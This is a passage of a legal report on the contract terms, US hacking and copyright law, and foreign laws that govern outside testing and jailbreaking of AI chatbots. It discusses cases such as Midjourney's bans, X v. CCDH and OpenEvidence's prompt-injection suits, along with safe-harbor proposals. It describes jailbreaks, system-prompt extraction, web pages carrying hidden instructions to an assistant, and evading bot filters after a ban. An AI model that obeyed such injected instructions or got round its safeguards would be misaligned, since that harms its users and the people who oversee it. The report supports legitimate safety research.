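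The Llama 2 license forbade using the model's outputs to improve other large language models. Meta loosened this restriction in the Llama 3.1 license, which allowed such use if the new model's name began with "Llama".

### Publishing the results

Software companies have long tried to control published performance tests. In 1983 David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin published a comparison of database programs in which Oracle's did badly. Oracle added a license term forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied it. Lawyers still call such a term a DeWitt clause.

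The restrictions in OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer terms do not include one. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI says it "welcome[s] research publications" related to its API, including work on safety and bias. It also says it may take "appropriate actions" over publications about security or misuse, and asks researchers to report safety problems through its disclosure program.

The same policy prohibits users from sharing content that breaks OpenAI's content rules or may offend others. Taken literally, it lets a team publish the percentage of harmful answers but not the answers. OpenAI wrote the policy for social media posts and co-written books, and its sample wording still refers to GPT-3. Even so, the consumer terms require users to follow it.

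The May 2025 version of OpenAI's API agreement, since updated, has a "No Publicity" clause that forbids either side from putting the other's name on its "websites, media, or marketing materials" without written permission. The clause is probably meant to stop customers from implying an endorsement, but it could also cover a laboratory's web page that names OpenAI as the developer of a GPT model that failed a safety test.

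Anthropic's consumer terms come closest to a ban on unwelcome findings. They forbid using the services for conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to detriment, "including reputational harms". That clause could cover an accurate test that leads to an embarrassing headline. Anthropic could answer that the clause concerns how people use Claude, not what they write afterward. A company that invites outside evaluation would do better to delete the phrase than rely on that distinction.

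US law limits what such a clause could prohibit. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews, and its definition of a review includes a "performance assessment". A California statute similarly protects consumers' statements about goods and services. In 2003 a New York court barred Network Associates, the maker of McAfee antivirus software, from using license language that prohibited customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without its consent. These protections best fit someone with a personal chatbot subscription. It is less certain that they cover a university that signed an API agreement, because both statutes were written for consumers.

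For a study like the medical one, the clauses come out roughly as follows.

| Part of the study | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions typed by hand | Unclear, because of "unsolicited safety testing" | No specific ban |
| The same questions sent by script | Banned in ChatGPT; through the API, as unclear as typing them | Banned in the consumer apps; no specific ban through the API |
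| Jailbreaks | Banned unless OpenAI grants an exception | Banned without authorization |
| Training a grading model on the answers | Allowed if it does not compete with OpenAI's products | Needs authorization |
| Publishing overall scores | No specific ban | No specific ban, but the consumer terms mention reputational harm |

### What a breach can cost

A company needs little evidence to suspend an account. OpenAI may suspend or delete a consumer account if it "determine[s]" that the user broke its terms, or that the use could cause risk or harm to OpenAI or anyone else. Anthropic may warn a user it suspects of a violation, or slow, suspend or end their access. Neither company has to show that a test caused harm. API customers have slightly more protection, since OpenAI's May 2025 agreement promised reasonable efforts to notify them before a suspension, though it allowed immediate action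 when necessary.

Researchers cannot treat a company's past tolerance as permission. Companies have ignored hundreds of jailbreak papers, but under OpenAI's consumer terms, failing to enforce a rule does not waive the right to enforce it later.

To win money for breach of contract, a company usually has to show that the breach caused it a loss. In general it can recover only losses that the two sides could have foreseen when they made the contract. Six hundred prompts sent to an API cause little loss of this kind, because the customer paid for them. A company might claim the staff time it spent investigating, or the cost of extra computing if a script overloaded a free service. Where it proves a breach but no loss, a court may award a token sum. (Whether breaking the terms can also be a crime is a separate question.)

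The contract may further limit how much a researcher owes. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's API customers were generally liable for no more than they had paid in the previous twelve months. But the limit did not apply to "willful misconduct", and OpenAI could argue that a researcher who read the ban on jailbreaks and then wrote sixty of them had acted willfully. If a customer broke the agreement's list of restrictions, OpenAI could also claim lost profits and other indirect losses, which the contract otherwise excluded.

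Under a harsher provision in Anthropic's consumer terms, users agree to cover the company's losses, including legal fees, arising from their "breach or alleged breach". Courts often read such promises as covering claims that outsiders bring against the company, not the company's own suits against its users. The provision should still worry researchers without a university or insurer to pay, because it applies even when a breach is only alleged.

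Most claims between OpenAI and a ChatGPT user go to arbitration, a private procedure in which a paid decision-maker replaces the judge. New users can opt out within 30 days of creating an account, and a research team that might want a public hearing should consider opting out. OpenAI can seek an injunction to stop unauthorized use of its service without arbitrating first. It is unlikely to get an injunction against publishing the paper, because US courts very rarely block speech in advance.

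### Midjourney and Reid Southen

In December 2023, Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on Hollywood films, found that a new version of the image generator Midjourney produced pictures very close to frames from well-known movies. He and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, described their tests in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. Some of their prompts named a film, but the single word "screencap" also produced recognizable characters.

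Marcus and Southen report that Midjourney banned Southen after he posted his first results, and banned him again after he reported more from a second account. He opened two further accounts to finish the project and lost those too. The company did not refund his subscriptions. Shortly before Christmas, it also added a term against using the service to try to violate other people's intellectual property, and said that violators could face legal action or a permanent ban. Marcus and Southen thought the new wording could discourage red teaming, though they could only infer the company's motives.

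The replacement accounts are the weakest part of Southen's position. A company that may ban a customer can usually object when the same person signs up again, and Anthropic's policy now explicitly forbids signing up again after a ban. But Southen could not continue without a new account, because only Midjourney's users could make pictures with its model. His findings also mattered outside research. In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney for copyright infringement over images of their characters.

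Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, relied on this case when they described unexplained suspensions in 2024. One well-documented case cannot show how often such suspensions happened. The group's informal discussions suggest that such cases make researchers who keep their accounts more cautious. Many wait to see what happens to whoever tests something first, then copy that person's limits. Some choose milder tests, such as studying text when images would be more revealing.

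Written procedures have improved since 2024, when Longpre and colleagues found that users often had no formal way to appeal a suspension. OpenAI now explains in its terms how to appeal, and Anthropic also has an appeals process. Anthropic added warnings to its list of possible penalties in its November 2026 policy. Both companies now mention case-by-case permission for some otherwise forbidden uses. But few appeals to Anthropic succeeded in late 2025.

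A researcher who loses an appeal rarely has a legal right to get the account back. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that the EU's AI Act requires some developers to red-team their models but sets no minimum conditions for outsiders' access. The United Kingdom and the United States had only non-binding proposals.

### X Corp. v. CCDH

The leading US case on using a contract to punish published research is about social media. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that criticizes platforms for hosting hate speech and false information. In February 2023 it published a report on ten banned accounts that Twitter, now X, had reinstated. CCDH used a program to collect the accounts' posts and estimated that the accounts could bring the company up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue. X's terms forbade automated collection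 without permission.

X sued CCDH in July 2023 for breach of contract and under the CFAA, among other claims. It said advertisers had left because of CCDH's work and asked for tens of millions of dollars. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that CCDH had published something false.

Judge Charles Breyer of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the suit in March 2024, concluding that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech. The losses X claimed for breach of contract came from advertisers' reactions to the reports, not from the collection of posts itself. X could not recover damages for harm to its reputation without meeting the requirements of a defamation claim. The judge also struck the state-law claims under California's anti-SLAPP law. A similar law in British Columbia had given Linkletter little help.

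The same reasoning applies well to AI evaluation. If a hospital cancels its chatbot subscription after reading a paper that says the chatbot recommends dangerous doses, the chatbot company loses money because of what the paper reported. It would have lost the same amount if the researchers had typed every question by hand instead of using a script. Under Breyer's approach, the company cannot recover that loss by suing the researchers for breaking its ban on scripts.

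But the ruling does not give researchers permission to ignore terms of service. It left X's ban on automated collection in place and does not prevent a company from closing an account. A company that proved the testing itself caused damage, such as a crashed server, would have a stronger claim than X did. The decision came from a trial court, so other judges do not have to follow it. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and anyone planning to rely on the ruling should check the status of the appeal.

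### Why companies write such broad terms

Companies defend these clauses by arguing that research and misuse look alike in their logs. A chemist checking the safeguards and someone who wants to make nerve gas could send the same request for instructions. If saying "this is research" were enough to avoid a ban, attackers would say it too. Longpre and colleagues accept that the two are hard to tell apart, but think that independent reviewers could help and that companies could examine disputed suspensions afterward.

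They also argue that strict terms may leave attackers knowing more about a model's weaknesses than the people trying to fix them, because criminals ignore usage policies while researchers with careers to protect obey them.

The similarity between logs of research and logs of misuse is a good reason for automatic blocks and even quick suspensions, because waiting for proof could be dangerous. It is a much weaker reason to keep an account closed once the company knows who the researchers are and what they were testing. It does not justify a clause about reputational harm, which has no role in detecting misuse. OpenAI gives a different reason for limiting training on its outputs, which is that another model trained on them can gain the capabilities of OpenAI's models without the safeguards.

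### The three medical chatbots

Suppose 540 of the university team's 600 prompts are ordinary questions and 60 are jailbreaks. Company A's API contract allows scripts, and its usage policy resembles Anthropic's. The team should run the ordinary questions first, save the answers on its own computers, and ask for permission before sending the jailbreaks. If Company A then closes the account over the jailbreaks, the team still has most of its study. The ordinary questions are also enough for the main purpose, because if the chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one in a hundred of them, the team has only about a 0.4 percent chance of missing the problem entirely.

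Company B's terms forbid automated queries to its app, so the team types the ordinary questions by hand, which takes nine hours at one a minute. If the terms also forbid something like "unsolicited safety testing", typing by hand does not remove the risk of breaching them. The team can ask B in writing what the phrase means, or go ahead and accept that it may lose the account. It should not use accounts the researchers need for other work.

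Company C cannot suspend anyone, because the model runs on the university's machines, but its license may let it end the team's right to use the model. Llama licenses, for example, allow Meta to end the agreement after a breach and require the user to delete the model. If C's license has a similar term and bans circumventing safety measures, C could end the agreement over the 60 jailbreaks. C would have trouble proving that tests on someone else's computers had caused it a financial loss.

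## Whether testing a model breaks hacking or copyright law

In the United States, breaking a chatbot's terms of service is probably not a crime in itself. The Supreme Court narrowed the main hacking statute, the CFAA, in 2021, and a researcher who sends ordinary questions from their own account runs little risk under it. American courts have not settled whether jailbreaking a model, or using prompts to get past its safeguards, counts as hacking. The risk is much higher for someone who uses stolen credentials or returns under a new name after a ban. DMCA Section 1201, which forbids getting around digital locks on copyrighted works, is a smaller risk because the Copyright Office said in 2024 that it does not cover jailbreak prompts.

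### Access and authorization

Two parts of the CFAA matter most to testers. One forbids obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It applies to "protected computers", which courts take to mean almost any computer connected to the internet. The other forbids knowingly sending a program, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging such a computer. Prosecutors can bring charges under either part, and a company that has suffered enough loss can sue.

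Sending a prompt to a company's chatbot is almost certainly "access" under the CFAA, because the model runs on the company's servers, and the reply is "information." A researcher who runs a downloaded model on a university computer doesn't access the company's computers, so very little of that work could fall under the CFAA.

Authorization is harder to determine because a researcher with a valid account has some, unlike someone who logs in with a stolen password, and the dispute is about whether a particular test exceeds it. For years, federal appeals courts disagreed on how to decide this. Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, counted four circuits that treated use for an improper purpose, such as breaching terms of service, as exceeding authorized access. Three others required the user to get past a technical barrier, so the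 same test could have been lawful in California and a crime in Massachusetts.

### Sandvig and Van Buren

The case closest to AI evaluation is *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Academic researchers wanted to test whether job websites discriminate by race and gender. They planned to give the sites false information, which the sites' terms forbade. Before starting, they sued the government, arguing that the CFAA chilled their speech.

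The ACLU of D.C., which represented the researchers, says in its case history, *Sandvig v. Barr*, that in 2018 the court read the statute as prohibiting one part of their plan, creating fictitious accounts. In March 2020 Judge John Bates held instead that the CFAA "does not criminalize mere terms-of-service violations on consumer websites", according to an excerpt on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Since the research was no crime, he dismissed the case as moot. The researchers got the interpretation they wanted but no order protecting them, and the ACLU cautions that the ruling was one judge's opinion.

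The Supreme Court took up the same disagreement a year later in Van Buren v. United States. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to search a law enforcement database after a man working with the FBI offered him money to do so. The Court ruled 6–3 that he had not violated the CFAA, because the act does not punish people for obtaining information they may lawfully access and then using it for a forbidden purpose, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who called the test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". Under this test, a person either can or cannot enter a system, and either can or cannot reach certain areas inside it.

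On this reasoning, a rule against using a chatbot for safety testing restricts the purpose of access, so a customer who breaks it has not hacked anything. Barrett worried that the government's broader reading would turn millions of people who break computer-use policies into criminals.

In a footnote, the Court declined to decide whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* points out that the opinion also does not explain how a wrongdoer must get around a gate. A company could therefore still argue that its terms put certain information, such as the system prompt, off limits to every user.

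Ignoring a personal ban carries more legal risk than breaking a service's general terms. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that violating a website's terms does not, on its own, break the CFAA. But Power Ventures had kept collecting data through users' accounts after Facebook sent it a demand letter and blocked its internet addresses, and the court held that this continued access was unauthorized. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), the same court found that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages anyone can read without a password, but most chatbot tests involve an account. Researchers who keep using a service after receiving a letter telling them to stop therefore face a real risk of liability under Power Ventures.

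### Loss and damage

A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses within one year. These losses include the reasonable costs of responding to an offense, assessing damage and restoring data, as well as revenue lost when a service is interrupted. Prosecutors do not need to show such a loss for the basic offense of obtaining information, which is a misdemeanor unless there are aggravating facts.

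Van Buren made the $5,000 loss threshold harder to meet, because the Court tied loss to technological harms such as corrupted files. Judge Breyer relied on that point when he dismissed X's CFAA claim against the CCDH. Without that limit, a company could easily reach the threshold through staff time alone, since it decides how long to investigate and 50 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour comes to $5,000. With the limit, a company that found a jailbreak in its logs and spent a week reading them would have trouble showing that the researcher had corrupted any files.

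The damage provision can apply even if the user was authorized to enter the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report on an expert workshop, noted that many attacks on AI may involve no unauthorized access, while the statute defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or a system. A test that floods a service until it slows down for other customers could meet that definition. An appeals court has allowed a damage claim against a union whose mass email campaign disrupted a homebuilder's systems.

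### Whether a jailbreak is unauthorized access

Siva Kumar and colleagues analyzed eight kinds of attack on a paid machine learning service, assuming that the tester had a legitimate account and that the terms were modeled on Google's. Writing before Van Buren, they predicted that the Court would choose the narrow reading, which requires a technical barrier. On that reading, they reached the following answers for the main types of attack.

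| What the tester does | Illegal access? | Illegal damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Alters an input to get a wrong answer | No | No |
| Infers private training data, or copies the model, from its answers | No | No |
| Makes the model do a task it was not built for | No | Yes |
| Corrupts the data the model learns from | No | Yes |
| Exploits a flaw in the software around the model | Yes | Yes |

They reasoned that someone who only sends queries and studies the replies has not bypassed a barrier to access, even if the replies reveal more than the company intended. They thought this interpretation would also improve security, because companies that could no longer rely on their terms would have to build better defenses.

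The "yes" for making a model do an unintended task is harder to accept for chatbots. The authors had in mind an image classifier that other researchers had repurposed to count squares, and they thought this impaired the system's integrity. But a jailbreak usually changes the replies in one conversation and leaves the model unchanged for everyone else, so the company seems to have nothing to repair.

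Three of the four authors returned to the subject after chatbots became popular, and were much less reassuring. In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar (2024) argue that there is a reasonable case that prompting a model past its safeguards violates the CFAA, even in good-faith testing. They call this prompt injection, a term they use to include jailbreaks.

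Van Buren is hard to apply to language models because it refers to "areas" of a computer. The Court had files, folders and databases in mind, and a language model has no obvious folders. Some passages describe a user entering a forbidden area. If a violation requires entry, a jailbreak is probably lawful, because the tester only types in the box provided to users. Albert and colleagues compare this to a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but isn't breaking in.

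In other passages, the only question is whether the user obtained information from an area that was off limits. If that is enough, how the tester got the information doesn't matter. A safety filter or a hidden instruction might put the information off limits, and getting the model to reveal it would then exceed authorized access.

Supporters of liability often compare jailbreaks to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form to make the site reveal or change restricted data. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers SQL injection unauthorized and illegal. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that courts should treat prompt injection the same way and that making a model generate forbidden content counts as obtaining information.

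Comparing a model's safeguards to a gate works better for secrets than for bad advice. If a tester gets a chatbot to print another customer's medical record, the record existed before the test and the company was trying to keep it private. If the tester instead gets a dangerous dose for a children's medicine, the model composed that answer on request, and the same information may be in a library. Calling a safeguard a gate is also a stretch because, unlike a password, it can be inconsistent: a model may refuse a question once and answer it a minute later. Still, the CFAA doesn't specify how effective a barrier has to be, and a judge could decide that a poor one counts.

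A researcher with good motives can still violate the CFAA. Albert and colleagues explain that the law requires an intent to gain the access, and courts do not require an intent to harm anyone. Only authorization is sure to protect a researcher. Albert and colleagues also explore a First Amendment defense, since most prompts are sentences in ordinary English, but a researcher could use it only once already in court.

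If someone hides instructions in a web page, and a user's assistant reads the page and reveals private data, the innocent user is the one who accessed the system. Cornell Policy Review's *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that a strict reading of Van Buren may mean that nobody exceeded authorized access. Relying on that gap would be risky for researchers, because the damage provision and other laws may still apply.

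### What companies have argued in court

#### OpenAI and the New York Times

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and supported its complaint with examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. Two months later, OpenAI told the court that the Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products with "deceptive prompts" that broke the company's terms of use. The newspaper's lawyers answered that the Times had simply used ChatGPT to look for evidence of copying.

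OpenAI made the accusation while asking the judge to dismiss parts of the Times's case. It was not suing the Times under the CFAA, so the judge did not have to decide whether the prompts were hacking. In 2025 he let the main copyright claims go ahead. The accusation set no legal rule, but it worried researchers because many of them do every week what OpenAI had called hacking.

#### OpenEvidence and its competitors

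A lawsuit filed in February 2025 tested the question more directly. OpenEvidence, which makes a chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's chief medical officer, Louis Mullie, in federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged dozens of prompt injection attacks and the use of stolen credentials, all aimed at copying its product. Its claims included trade secret theft, breach of contract and violations of the CFAA and the DMCA.

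Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a much smaller event. According to Pathway, the core of the case was one 15-minute chat in November 2024, in which the chatbot kept answering that the questions were outside its scope. Mullie, a Canadian doctor with no valid US provider number, had registered under his real name but entered an invalid number. Pathway added that an OpenEvidence engineer had posed as a doctor to get into Pathway's product.

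Its CFAA defense was that the site was open to the public, so there was no barrier to access, and that Mullie had obtained nothing. It also disputed the loss, because OpenEvidence had put the cost of blocking Pathway's accounts at $5,000 or more without claiming that the chat had damaged its systems. An academic evaluator could make similar arguments, although the argument that nothing was obtained fails if the test succeeds in extracting information.

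The court never decided whether Pathway was right, because OpenEvidence dropped the suit in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence planned to press the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). It settled a third suit, against Veracity Health, soon afterward, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025). It also settled with Doximity, according to Hughes's *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) observed that the Pathway case had raised key issues and left them unanswered.

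All the defendants were competitors whom OpenEvidence accused of stealing business secrets. A university team that publishes a model's dosing errors has a different purpose, and its paper would be hard to call a copycat product. But the CFAA has no separate rule for universities, and OpenEvidence's theory of access would also cover a researcher who tried to extract a system prompt to see what instructions a company had given its model.

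#### Microsoft and stolen access

Microsoft had a stronger case in December 2024, when it sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen customers' access keys to its Azure OpenAI Service and sold others a way to use the service to make harmful images. It relied on the CFAA and the DMCA, among other laws. The judge issued a temporary restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the defendants, who lived in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

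The stolen keys set this case apart from a jailbreak by a paying customer. Under any reading of Van Buren, a person who uses someone else's key without permission lacks authorized access. The early orders therefore give little guidance on whether bypassing safeguards is illegal for a user with a valid account.

### DMCA Section 1201

Congress passed Section 1201 in 1998 with encryption and passwords in mind. It bans bypassing these protections and supplying tools made to bypass them. The ban on supplying tools could affect a researcher who publishes working code.

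A company suing under Section 1201 does not have to prove a $5,000 loss. It can ask for between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention instead of its actual damages. If a court treated each of the medical team's 60 jailbreaks as a separate act, the damages would total between $12,000 and $150,000.

The company would first have to identify a copyrighted work that its access controls protect. US copyright requires a human author, so a chatbot's answer about a child's medicine probably doesn't qualify, though the system prompt or the company's software might. Appeals courts also disagree on whether the circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement. The judge in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity declined to take a side, finding that Reddit's claim met the requirement anyway.

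#### The request for an AI exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. An existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but it requires the owner's or operator's permission to test someone else's computer system. The exemption is therefore of little use to outsiders testing a company's chatbot.

In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers and their supporters asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI. It would have covered work on harmful or undesirable outputs, including biased and sexually explicit content and material that infringes copyright. The Office refused. The Register, Shira Perlmutter, acknowledged that AI trustworthiness was important but thought Congress or another agency might be better placed to act. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking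 Carveout* quotes her main reason, that the problems researchers described came from "third-party control of online platforms" and not from Section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, had recommended differently.

Perlmutter refused the exemption, but her reasoning still helps researchers. Pathway quoted her conclusion that Section 1201 "does not inhibit the research described by proponents" when they get around a model's safeguards by adversarial prompting or fine-tuning (further training). Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that the research was outside the scope of the law and that the decision was not a judgment on its value, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). An exemption would have been safer,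 because a judge can disagree with the Office's interpretation, but a company that sues over a jailbreak will have to argue that the interpretation is wrong.

The current exemptions took effect on October 28, 2024 and last three years. In the previous cycle, the Office invited petitions in June 2023 and decided 16 months later. A similar schedule would put the next petitions in the second half of 2026 and the decision in October 2027. Anyone who requests an AI exemption again will have to show that Section 1201 itself obstructs the research, which the last group failed to do. Different people may also make the decision, because President Trump dismissed both Perlmutter and the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in May 2025. Perlmutter went to court to keep her job.

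#### Bots and barriers

Perlmutter's conclusion about prompts does not cover a tester who defeats a system for keeping out automated programs. Two recent rulings suggest what counts as circumvention. In December 2025, a New York judge decided that OpenAI had not circumvented anything by ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks automated programs to stay away. The judge compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes the decision as the first of its kind in AI copyright litigation.

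In the suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, Reddit accused the companies of getting past an actual barrier, Google's SearchGuard defense against automated collection, to take Reddit posts from search results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court allowed circumvention claims against both companies to proceed. It found it plausible that Perplexity itself had circumvented SearchGuard, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the queries. The early ruling decided only whether Reddit had stated a case, and Reddit may still lose. A research team should still avoid paying a service to get its script past a chatbot's bot filter, since hiring someone else may not shift the liability.

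### The Justice Department's policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors to decline to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy does not protect someone who looks for flaws in a system to extort its owner.

Another part of the policy may be more useful to AI evaluators. Under it, prosecutors are not to bring charges merely because someone broke the terms of a service open to the public. The policy gives the example of creating fictional accounts on hiring or rental websites, which would cover much of what the Sandvig researchers planned.

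The policy has large gaps. It does not bind private companies, so OpenEvidence could have sued even if prosecutors approved of Pathway's test. It also does not bind state prosecutors, who have their own hacking laws, and the department could drop it at any time. The policy may not cover a test showing that a chatbot gives worse advice to women than to men, because that flaw, though serious, is not obviously a "security" flaw.

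That last gap matters most for a researcher who uses jailbreaks to study bias or harmful output, because the legality of the access is uncertain and the purpose may fall outside the policy. It matters less for ordinary questions, which are unlikely to violate the CFAA. Tests of AI agents can also raise CFAA problems if an agent enters someone else's system. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that a documented risk analysis can help defend against a claim of recklessness.

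### Hacking law in other countries

Under the United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offense by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorized. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage or loss, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The act was written without a defense for research in the public interest.

British courts have also taken a broader view of unauthorized access than the US Supreme Court. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held in a case about an American Express employee that permission to see one set of data does not extend to similar data. The employee was allowed to view some customer accounts but had opened others. A company could similarly argue that permission to use its chatbot doesn't extend to bypassing its safeguards. The knowledge requirement gives some protection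 to users who never read the terms, but a researcher who has read the ban on jailbreaks can't rely on it.

In December 2025 the UK security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a statutory defense for security researchers. His statement gives researchers no legal protection, so before relying on a defense they should check that Parliament has passed one and that it covers AI testing.

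A German case shows the risk of reporting a security flaw under a strict law. In 2021 a freelance programmer was investigating a problem for a customer of Modern Solution, a company whose software connected online shops to large marketplaces. He found a password stored in plain text in the software, used it to open a database, and discovered that it exposed the data of around 700,000 shoppers. The flaw became public after he reported it. Modern Solution went to the police, who searched his home and seized his equipment.

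A court in Jülich fined him €3,000 in January 2024 for obtaining data protected against unauthorized access, and a regional court upheld the conviction that November, even though the password was poorly protected. The same month, the Justice Ministry published a draft exemption for security research, but the governing coalition collapsed days later, before Parliament could pass it.

The programmer had used someone else's password to open other people's records, so his case is much closer to a test that extracts private data than to one that consists of questions about medicine doses. But the case weakens the argument that an unreliable safeguard can't be a legal barrier.

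Belgium gives security researchers a statutory defense. Under rules introduced in 2023 and revised in 2024, a researcher who looks for a vulnerability in an organization's systems without permission can avoid liability by acting without intent to harm and doing no more than is necessary. The researcher must send an initial report to both the organization and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of discovery, followed by a full report within 72 hours. The researcher also needs the center's agreement to publish.

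These rules are fairly easy to follow for someone who stumbles on an exposed database, but they fit AI evaluation less well. It may take weeks of statistical testing to establish that a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a hundred replies, so it is unclear when the 24 hours would begin. It is also unclear whether such an answer counts as a vulnerability. Academics may be reluctant, too, to let a government agency decide when they can publish.

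### Four ways to test the medical chatbots

For the hypothetical university team with 600 prompts, the risk under US hacking and copyright law depends more on how the team accesses each model than on how embarrassing the results are.

| Test design | CFAA | Section 1201 | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 600 prompts on a downloaded copy of Company C's model | No access to C's computers | Prompting is probably not circumvention | Very low |
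| The 540 ordinary questions through the team's own account with Company A | Authorized access | No lock to get around | Low |
| The 60 jailbreaks through the same account | Unsettled | Probably not circumvention | Moderate |
| A script that evades Company B's bot filter, run from new accounts after a ban | Probably unauthorized | Possible circumvention | High |

Company C's model is the safest to test, because the university controls both the computer and the copy of the model. C could still complain that the test breached its license, but it would struggle to describe the test as hacking.

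Asking Company A's model ordinary questions is nearly as safe. The team pays for access and uses it as A's other customers do. Even under Siva Kumar and colleagues' broad reading of the CFAA, a tester with an account does not violate the law by merely getting the model to answer wrongly. The team should keep its request rate within A's limits so that A cannot claim the test slowed its service.

Sending A the jailbreaks is riskier because a court could decide that A's safeguards put the answers off limits. The risk would be higher if the team were trying to extract A's system prompt or patients' records. But the team only wants to know whether the model will recommend a dangerous dose, so A would have difficulty showing that the team took protected information or caused $5,000 of technical harm. A lawsuit is unlikely, but the legal question is open enough that the team should get A's written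 permission first.

Several facts count against the team in the last design. B has told the team directly to stop, as Facebook told Power Ventures, and the script is built to defeat a technical barrier that B put up. Using invented names on the new accounts would make it harder for the team to claim good faith. If the team had run a simple script from its original account, with no ban or filter to evade, it would have broken B's contract but faced much less risk under the CFAA. Once B has closed the account, the team should stop testing B's app unless B gives written permission.

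## Getting permission through safe harbors, bounty programs and access agreements

A company can remove much of the legal risk of a test by permitting it. A tester with permission has not broken the contract and has a good defense against any claim of unauthorized access under the CFAA. Some companies publish a safe harbor, many run bug bounties, and a few sign access agreements with chosen evaluators. None of these works well for an outsider who wants to jailbreak a chatbot and publish the results. The large developers' safe harbors mostly protect people looking for software bugs, their jailbreak bounties require secrecy, and access agreements go to a handful of organizations.

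### The 2024 proposal

The safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues, a group of 23 authors, proposed in March 2024 has a legal part and a technical part. In the legal part, a company promises not to sue or threaten anyone who does good-faith research under its disclosure rules. It makes four commitments:

- It will not bring a DMCA claim over getting around its technical protections.
- It will treat the research as authorized under the CFAA and similar state laws.
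- It will waive any terms of service that forbid the research, for that purpose only.
- If someone else takes the researcher to court, it will make known that the researcher acted in good faith.

The waiver would help AI testers most, because breach of contract is the easiest claim to make against them.

A company that promises not to sue researchers can still suspend their accounts. In the technical part of the safe harbor, the company therefore promises "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It restores accounts that it suspended wrongly, runs an open appeals process, and lets independent reviewers consider requests for research access. It also must not limit a study on the grounds that the results could hurt its business.

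In return, researchers test only the systems the company has listed, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period. They avoid disrupting the service or invading anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they stop testing, report it and delete their copies.

The company still has to tell a researcher's account from an attacker's. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers and issue them access keys. Each institution would be responsible for misuse of its keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could undermine this system by accepting only friendly institutions. They also sketch a system in which researchers register a study in advance. If a filter later flagged the account, staff could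 check the flagged prompts against the registered topics and dates.

The paper compared the policies of seven developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbors for security research. Cohere had none, but its usage policy allowed "intentional stress testing" if users reported the harmful outputs they produced. Google, Inflection and Midjourney offered nothing similar.

OpenAI read an early draft of the paper and, in late January 2024, before it was published, extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research". The authors still found the scope ambiguous. Three months after the paper came out, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that several other companies had said they would change nothing until the government forced them to. All the leading companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report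 flaws.

### Who decides what good faith means

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Its safe harbor applies only to people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Meta reserved the same discretion in 2024.

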